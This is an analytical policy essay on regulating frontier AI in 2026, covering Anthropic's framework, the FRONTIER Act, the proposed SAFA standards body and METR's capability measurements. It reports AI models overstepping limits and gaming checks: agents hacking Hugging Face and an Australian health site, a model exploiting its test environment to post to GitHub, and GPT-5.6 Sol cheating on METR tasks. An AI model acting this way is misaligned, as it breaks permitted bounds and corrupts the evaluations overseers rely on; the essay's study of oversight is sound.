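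Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons why a late rule might be useless. Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it, and copies can spread before anyone has decided whether the model is dangerous. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, and a later standard could not have reversed the spread.

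The case for urgency rests on near misses and the pace of progress. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website. But no incident that the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in November.

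The case for binding duties now also depends on how much harm a rough rule would prevent. If nobody can tell which models are dangerous, a hurried capability test may prevent very little, but a duty to report incidents doesn't have this problem. The Australian government considered OpenAI's disclosure of the health website incident inadequate, and a reporting deadline would address that without any new science.

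Governments can also intervene in companies' work without a statute. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A statute would at least specify who may intervene and on what grounds.

### Anthropic's proposals: let outside evaluators judge

Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body instead, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international one. Amodei's agency would have to begin without the kind of numerical limit on catastrophic failures that aviation regulators have.

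Anthropic's more detailed proposal relies on expert opinion instead. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

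The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. Under one of Anthropic's options, a government agency could act if the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, so it would not need its own way of measuring it.

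Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It wants the government to publish standards for evaluators and help fund them, and it has separately advocated well-funded teams at NIST. It also expects some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, which would keep developers from choosing their own.

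A year earlier, Anthropic was asking only for transparency. Axios (2025) quoted Anthropic's view that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The new framework would make much more compulsory, but it isn't quite a reversal, since it still doesn't write any particular test into law.

The company has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and tell it within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only three kinds of danger would count: cyberattacks, biological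 weapons and a model that its developer can no longer control.

To halt the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend it. This power is much narrower than an agency's power to halt a model on its own. The damage figures give the judge a threshold for how bad the harm must be, but not for how likely it must be.

### The FRONTIER Act: license the people who write the tests

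The most developed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and would give the larger ones more duties. It would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties added at this level |
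|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

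The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, which requires no agreement about how safe a model should be. The licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so the missing standard mainly affects the verifier's work.

The bill deals with this by having verifiers propose their own methods. An organisation that wants a licence must submit its benchmarks and explain how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary, who can set up expert panels for advice, must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete or the verifier approves models with inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

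Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification of AI, praises this design because it doesn't fix one testing method in law. Competing verifiers can improve their methods while the legal goal stays the same. But a very large developer would hire its own verifier, and competition could reward the verifier with the easiest test. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can recognise a poor assessment before an accident exposes it.

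In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without first going to court. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would rule out some of the improvisation of 2026. The bill requires an "imminent catastrophic risk" but defines this only as a "present or impending" one and gives no probability.

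Binding duties enacted now would also take time to apply. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. A very large developer would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If that licence came three months after the rules, the developer could wait until about 21 months after enactment. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the one-year period would never start.

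The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which supports Mueller and Yoo's warning that legislation makes technical mistakes hard to fix. Anthropic anticipates in its framework that training a dangerous model may take less computing over time. If so, Congress would have to amend the law to cover models below the threshold.

Congress may not pass the bill soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump has dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

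### Proposals that leave the detail to government

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. NIST would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model. Everyone would use the same standards, but NIST would have to finish them before the audits could begin.

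*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would have agencies publish hazard levels within six months, about as long as the FRONTIER Act allows for its minimum requirements. The proposal addresses the gap more directly than the Act does, because officials would have to state what counts as dangerous. But six months is very little time to settle a question on which developers' own policies still differ, so the agencies would probably have to publish provisional levels and revise them as the evidence improved.

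Australia has committed itself to a law and postponed nearly all the detail. Its government had earlier dropped plans for mandatory guardrails, but on 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what companies would have to do:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment
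- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government released the recommendations of its review of the health website incident on the same day, which suggests that the incident helped change its mind. The announcement includes no draft legislation and doesn't specify which companies the duties would cover, what counts as a serious risk or what "rapidly" means. The last duty on the list would let the regulator tighten the rules as standards improve, but companies can't tell what they would have to change until the government settles these details.

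### What "adequate" means without a yardstick

Supporters of standards first made this objection to SB 1047's "reasonable assurance", but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Its central test is whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road".

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $100 billion and passes the model. Another who puts it at 3% calculates an expected loss of $300 billion and fails it. Neither has the data to show that the other is wrong, so the most important number in the bill's formula is a guess.

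One reply comes from negligence law. To decide whether someone took reasonable care, courts consider how likely and how serious a harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. They can also require more care than is customary in an industry. In the 1932 case of the tugboat T.J. Hooper, an American appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

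This is a good answer to the claim that a general duty is meaningless, but it works best when someone can point to a precaution the defendant should have taken, as the court could with the radios. Frontier AI has some obvious precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft, but no equally obvious way to establish that a model is safe to release. Courts also usually act after the harm, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst catastrophes.

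The negligence test is also better than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because it compares a safeguard's cost with the expected loss it would prevent. If the first verifier is right about the 1% risk and a $1 billion safeguard would halve it, the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, so a court would probably expect the developer to use it. On a literal reading of the bill's definition, the developer could skip it, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The more useful the model, the more avoidable risk the definition allows. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to use any safeguard that is worth its cost.

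Goal-based safety regulation applies similar reasoning before anyone gets hurt. The legislature sets a goal, and a more flexible document explains how to meet it. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators can approve detailed codes of practice and revise them without a new act of Parliament. In a prosecution, an employer that ignored a relevant code has to show that it met the legal duty in some other way. Since the 1980s, the European Union's product safety standards have similarly explained what legal terms such as "sufficiently robust" mean in practice.

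This arrangement answers the objection that any law passed now would have to contain a finished test, but it doesn't provide the test. British regulators had a large advantage in 1974 because factory inspectors had been learning about workplace dangers since 1833. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators without enough expertise can become dependent on the companies they oversee. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would face this problem with the first licence application, because the department would have to decide whether the applicant's benchmarks were good enough for evaluating a frontier model.

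## The case for an industry-run standards body

Under the FRONTIER Act, a government department would judge tests that it might not have the expertise to write. Supporters of an industry-run body would give this work to an organisation that the AI companies fund and help to run. They argue that developers know the most about their models, can agree on standards without waiting for Congress, and should pay for the testing.

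The claim that industry holds the relevant knowledge is largely right. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The government's own testing centre has also had unstable leadership. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the head of CAISSI (then called CAISI), the centre at NIST that tests frontier models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

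But developers could share what they know with a body run by others, and a government can charge companies for its work, as the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug makers. Speed is harder to get in other ways, because a voluntary body can start without a new law. Without one, though, it has no legal power over a company that ignores it.

### How FINRA works

Most of the proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Suppose someone wants to open a brokerage that sells shares to the public:

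1. The firm registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. With narrow exceptions, federal law also requires it to join FINRA, and its brokers have to pass qualifying exams.
2. It pays FINRA fees that depend mainly on its revenue, its number of brokers and its trading. FINRA gets no tax money.
3. It follows FINRA's rules. FINRA's board proposes each rule and files it with the SEC, which normally invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.
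4. FINRA inspects the firm's records and monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing.
5. If the firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally can't deal with the public without belonging to FINRA. The SEC's supervision may also be constitutionally required. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

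Even with this legal backing, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional fine than the cost of compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although public information indicated that at least 13 deserved it.

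### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* appeared on 14 July 2026, when he was running Google's AI work. He stepped down from that job in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

His standards body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* quotes him as saying that the makers of such models would "be encouraged to adopt best practices". These include publishing technical details, maintaining strong cybersecurity, vetting key staff and paying for safety research. The scheme would not cover start-ups and universities whose models fell below the thresholds.

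A frontier developer would share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, and try to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most of the board would be independent, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power.

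These reviews would be voluntary at first. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes Hassabis as writing that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests proved "effective and robust". Any frontier model, foreign or domestic, open or closed, would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, a benchmark-based definition of the frontier would cover a dangerous model that needed little computing to train. But the definition would be difficult to apply to an unreleased model from a company that refused to cooperate, because the standards body couldn't run its benchmarks without access to the model.

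The plan is least developed on the step from voluntary to compulsory. Hassabis set no date for it and didn't say who would judge whether the tests were effective. If the companies had a large say in that judgment, they would be deciding when their own obligations began. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, criticised the plan for being voluntary, although Kahn reports that he understood the pragmatic case for it. Bengio wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits.

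Voluntary industry standards can become binding, as they did in the American electricity industry. In 1968, after a major blackout, the industry set up what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Its reliability standards were voluntary for decades. They became enforceable only after Congress passed a law in 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

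Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, objected that Hassabis had "no plan for what to do" once the body found a model dangerous (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). The objection is a little unfair, because the compulsory version would keep a failed model off the American market, and Hassabis also told Axios that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. But a review before release does not address harm that a model causes inside the company before the review. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment so that it could post its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

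### Altman's international forum

Altman would start with an international forum, led by the United States and loosely based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. According to Axios, the forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

This gives the forum something to withhold from a government, which Hassabis's body would not have at the start. The threat would work best on countries that depend on American models and worst on China, which builds its own. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro. Neither the forum nor Hassabis's body would do much about a model that a government built for its own military, since that government wouldn't need to sell it.

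BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a "Paris call" that commits them to developing and following common technical standards. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### From a federal plan to SAFA

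For a few days in July, the Trump administration seemed likely to adopt something close to Hassabis's plan. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. But the SEC's authority covers securities firms, so such a body would probably have needed new powers from Congress to compel AI developers to do anything.

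The federal plan then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

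OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking by early September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

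SAFA's reported functions are to:

- support testing by outside organisations before a developer releases a model
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the promises that developers have already made into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, who its members would be, or what enforcement powers it would have. CAISSI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

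The three companies had begun looking for leaders and had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISSI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not yet contacted all the candidates.

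Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the other outlets mostly repeat its report. One news aggregator claimed that SAFA had already launched, but it seems to be mistaken. Other news coverage up to 4 December 2026 includes no launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

Because of the delay, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may choose their auditors before SAFA has set any qualifications for auditors. The three companies also signed the White House's voluntary accord and have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on a White House statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

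| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to take part? | Yes, to deal with the public | Not at first; later, to deploy frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |
| Who has most seats on the board? | Public representatives | Independent members | Not reported |
| What can it do to a firm that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Nothing definite at first; later, keep its model off the US market | Undecided |

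### The Frontier Model Forum and Appia

The same three companies already belong to an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, described plans for better tests and a "public library of solutions". The Forum now says it identifies best practices and supports standards, advances research, and helps its members and others share information.

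SAFA would go further if it qualified auditors and required developers to meet its standards. Without a way to enforce them, it could largely duplicate the Forum's work. According to 李, someone who had been involved with the Forum made a similar complaint to The Information, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

The Appia Foundation, by contrast, will turn existing international standards and frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This could spare companies from repeating one another's work when one firm supplies a model and another builds a product on it. OpenAI helped to found Appia, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software projects, hosts it.

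Appia could make ISO/IEC 42001 easier to audit, for example by specifying what evidence a company must show. But that standard contains no limit on dangerous capabilities, so a practical version would include one only if Appia's members agreed on it themselves.

OpenAI also says a report on a frontier test should disclose which system the assessors tested, what tools the model could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. This would be a sensible early standard for SAFA or Appia. Developers could agree to it without first agreeing on a passing score, and outsiders could more easily tell whether two tests were comparable.

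### When rivals agree on standards

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less. But standards often help customers, for instance by making products safer or compatible, so an American court will usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harms. The legal risk for AI companies depends heavily on what they agree to do. A shared format for test reports takes almost nothing away from customers, but an agreement to delay new models directly reduces competition, even if the delay makes everyone safer.

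A safety motive isn't a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. SAFA's founders could argue that a release test differs from a ban on price competition, but an open-ended agreement to slow down would be harder to defend.

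How a standards body votes also matters. In the 1980s, a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies paid for about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturer was not immune from an antitrust claim. A frontier safety standard could raise the same issue if closed-model developers wrote a requirement that open models could not meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

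FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits that SAFA would lack. In 1963, the Supreme Court let two dealers sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off their connections to its members without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, which counted against the exchange. In 1975, the Court found the exchange immune from antitrust liability for fixing its members' commissions, largely because the SEC supervised those rates. A SAFA without government oversight would be closer to the exchange's position in the 1963 case.

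The 2004 statute that shields open and balanced standards organisations would not solve the problem even if SAFA qualified, because it protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in its work. European guidelines treat a standard as generally safe if anyone can join the process, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. An industry body that punished companies for not complying would fail the last condition.

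The companies could ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. A favourable letter would reduce the antitrust risk, but it wouldn't stop a rival such as Cohere from suing. Congress could go further by exempting specific safety agreements from antitrust law and putting an agency in charge of them. This would add government oversight, which the plan for SAFA doesn't include.

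### California's version

California uses private expertise but keeps it separate from the developers. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess how safe AI models are. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

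The two laws divide the work much as the FRONTIER Act does. An auditor on the registry checks whether a system complies with state law, while a verification organisation assesses its safety and risk.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Newsom on his latest recommendations, has long argued for what she calls regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must choose one and pay for its services. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes. The FRONTIER Act uses competing verifiers in much the same way, and both approaches risk lenient oversight.

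In November 2026, Newsom's advisers recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. This would give verifiers a common minimum, but California would have to work out what it should be. The federal government could also end the experiment early. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

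### Where the FINRA comparison fails

FINRA and SAFA differ mainly in their legal authority. FINRA can discipline a broker because Congress made membership a condition of doing business and had the SEC oversee FINRA. If OpenAI rejected a SAFA standard, SAFA could at most expel it and publicise the dispute, and OpenAI could go on selling its models. Hassabis's original plan addressed this problem because it called for federal oversight and a later condition on market access, but SAFA would start without either.

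SAFA would also depend on far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees roughly 3,000 firms and can usually lose one without much harm. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared SAFA's costs equally, a single departure would cut its budget by a third. SAFA's staff would know this when deciding whether to fail a founding member's model. Nguyen and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

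FINRA's subject is also easier to assess. Its inspectors can check a broker's records to see whether a client's money is missing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment: models outgrow benchmarks, published results often leave out their uncertainty, and a system may change the day after it is certified, so that the certificate no longer describes it. Some findings about frontier models would also be national security secrets, which FINRA's examinations have never produced. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

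Nguyen and colleagues would still build a similar body, but they would separate its functions. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", with no contribution from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. This arrangement is better than SAFA's because it uses the companies' money and technical skill without letting them define what counts as passing, although someone would have to find the neutral funding.

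### Accepting the offer and making it enforceable

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body, and Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In response, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and companies are required to follow them. Otherwise, it argues, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

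The standards Brookings proposes would cover catastrophic risk and also how the largest companies use their control of models and computing power, including whether smaller developers can get access to them. This might reassure a company like Cohere, but it would add a second set of disputes to a process whose participants already have trouble agreeing on safety tests.

The models for enforcement come from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that fail them, which makes banks wary of dealing with those countries. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks should hold, and national regulators then enforce the requirements.

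Unlike FINRA, these examples show how an international body with no power over companies can still write effective standards. Those standards worked because most member countries already had regulators with authority over banks. Most G7 countries have nothing comparable for frontier AI, so accepting the offer on Brookings's terms would usually also require a new law. The companies could start drafting standards while legislatures worked on the law, which would preserve some of the speed that makes an industry body attractive.

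Governments could apply some pressure sooner through purchasing, for instance by buying frontier models only from developers that met the new standard. American agencies already have to prefer consensus standards in their purchasing, but SAFA's standards would qualify only if SAFA were open and balanced. A purchasing rule also would not influence a developer that didn't want government contracts.

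## Which safety questions are still open research problems

An open forum, SAFA and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would all have to decide what a frontier model must do to pass. People who want standards before laws expect this to take time because the science isn't ready. That could mean nobody knows how to measure something important, or that good methods exist but developers don't use them. In the second case, waiting for more research would achieve little.

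### Counting the open problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) aims to list the unresolved questions at each stage of risk management in the ISO standards, based on a review of the research on each stage. Ziosi also led the 2025 comparison of company frameworks with formal standards.

The paper labels every question by type of problem. Some questions have no scientific or technical consensus on the answer. Others involve a conflict with established risk management, either because a method from other industries fits frontier AI badly or because developers' current habits undermine it. The rest involve poor implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but somebody isn't doing it well. The paper gives no totals, but its labels add up to 39 problems.

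| Stage | Unsettled science | Conflict with established methods | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing risks | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 12 |

About a fifth of the problems are unsettled science, and most of those arise in analysing risks, the stage that includes testing models.

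Little can be inferred from these proportions. Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative and warn that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists 16 technical challenges for open-weight models alone. The problems also differ enormously in size. One of the eight scientific problems, how to steer an AI system's behaviour reliably towards safety, is a large part of the field.

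Some of the labels are also debatable. One problem on the list is how to rely on controls over a model's behaviour when that behaviour becomes too complex for anyone to evaluate the controls properly. Ziosi and colleagues label this a conflict with established methods, but it looks like unsettled science as well. Relabelling five such problems would raise the share classed as scientific from a fifth to a third.

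### Which problems are a reason to wait

The eight scientific problems are how to:

- establish how well safeguards work when few have a long record of use
- design capability tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve
- infer real-world effects from test results
- give outside assessors deep access without exposing secrets or enabling misuse
- trace harm back to a particular model while protecting privacy and security
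- model risks thoroughly when there is little historical data
- make safeguards inside a model last
- steer a system's behaviour reliably

It is fair to postpone a rule that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. If nobody knows how to make a model permanently forget how to build a weapon, a law requiring developers to do so would either ban the model or go unenforced. But this argument applies only to that requirement, not to duties such as incident reporting.

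Waiting also helps only if someone does the research in the meantime. Ziosi and colleagues name developers' own teams first among those who should work on each of the eight problems, and name standards bodies for only two. A legislature that waits for the science is therefore waiting largely for the companies it might regulate. Frazier's complaint that such research rarely earns companies anything also applies here.

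More research would help much less with the twelve implementation problems. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although methods for doing so exist. When developers publish model documentation, the sections on limitations and evaluation are among those they most often leave blank. Four of the twelve problems are explicitly about incentives, such as how to encourage independent assessment without making assessors depend on the companies they assess.

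METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates that last problem (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Fixing this problem doesn't require more experiments, because a contract or statute could give evaluators the right to publish.

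The 19 conflicts with established methods are harder to classify. Many of them require someone to choose between defensible options, for example when deciding whether a developer may offset a higher risk of one harm by lowering the risk of another. Standards committees routinely make such choices, so these conflicts are a stronger reason to set up a forum soon than to delay a law.

### Measuring a dangerous capability

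A rule that applies only to models above some level of capability needs a measurement that two laboratories can repeat. One of the best-known measures is METR's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. If a model succeeds on half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and on fewer of the longer ones, its horizon is about two hours.

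GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on these tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

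Suppose a law requires special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, which is roughly a working week.

| How the evaluator scores cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Passes |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Exceeds the limit |
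| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Exceeds the limit |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, so the scoring convention alone decides whether the model passes.

That holds if the law uses only the central estimate. With METR's usual scoring, the confidence interval ends right at 40 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating, the interval runs from well below the limit to far above it. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that its model was under the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would be borderline even with the most favourable scoring. If the regulator instead had to show that the model was over the limit, it could not do so for GPT-5.6 Sol when the evaluator left out the cheating. The drafters would therefore have to choose a scoring convention and decide whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof.

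Each convention is defensible. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants to know whether the model can do a job properly. For a safety rule, though, a model that gets around restrictions is arguably showing the ability people worry about. Counting the attempt as a success can overstate what the model can do, because finding a shortcut to an answer doesn't show that it could do a week of ordinary engineering. Leaving the attempts out avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

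A committee could simply pick a convention, but the shortage of long tasks is harder to fix. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust, and a 40-hour limit would fall in a range the suite barely covers. Extending the suite would mean writing and checking many tasks that take people a week or longer, and the next models might be able to complete those too.

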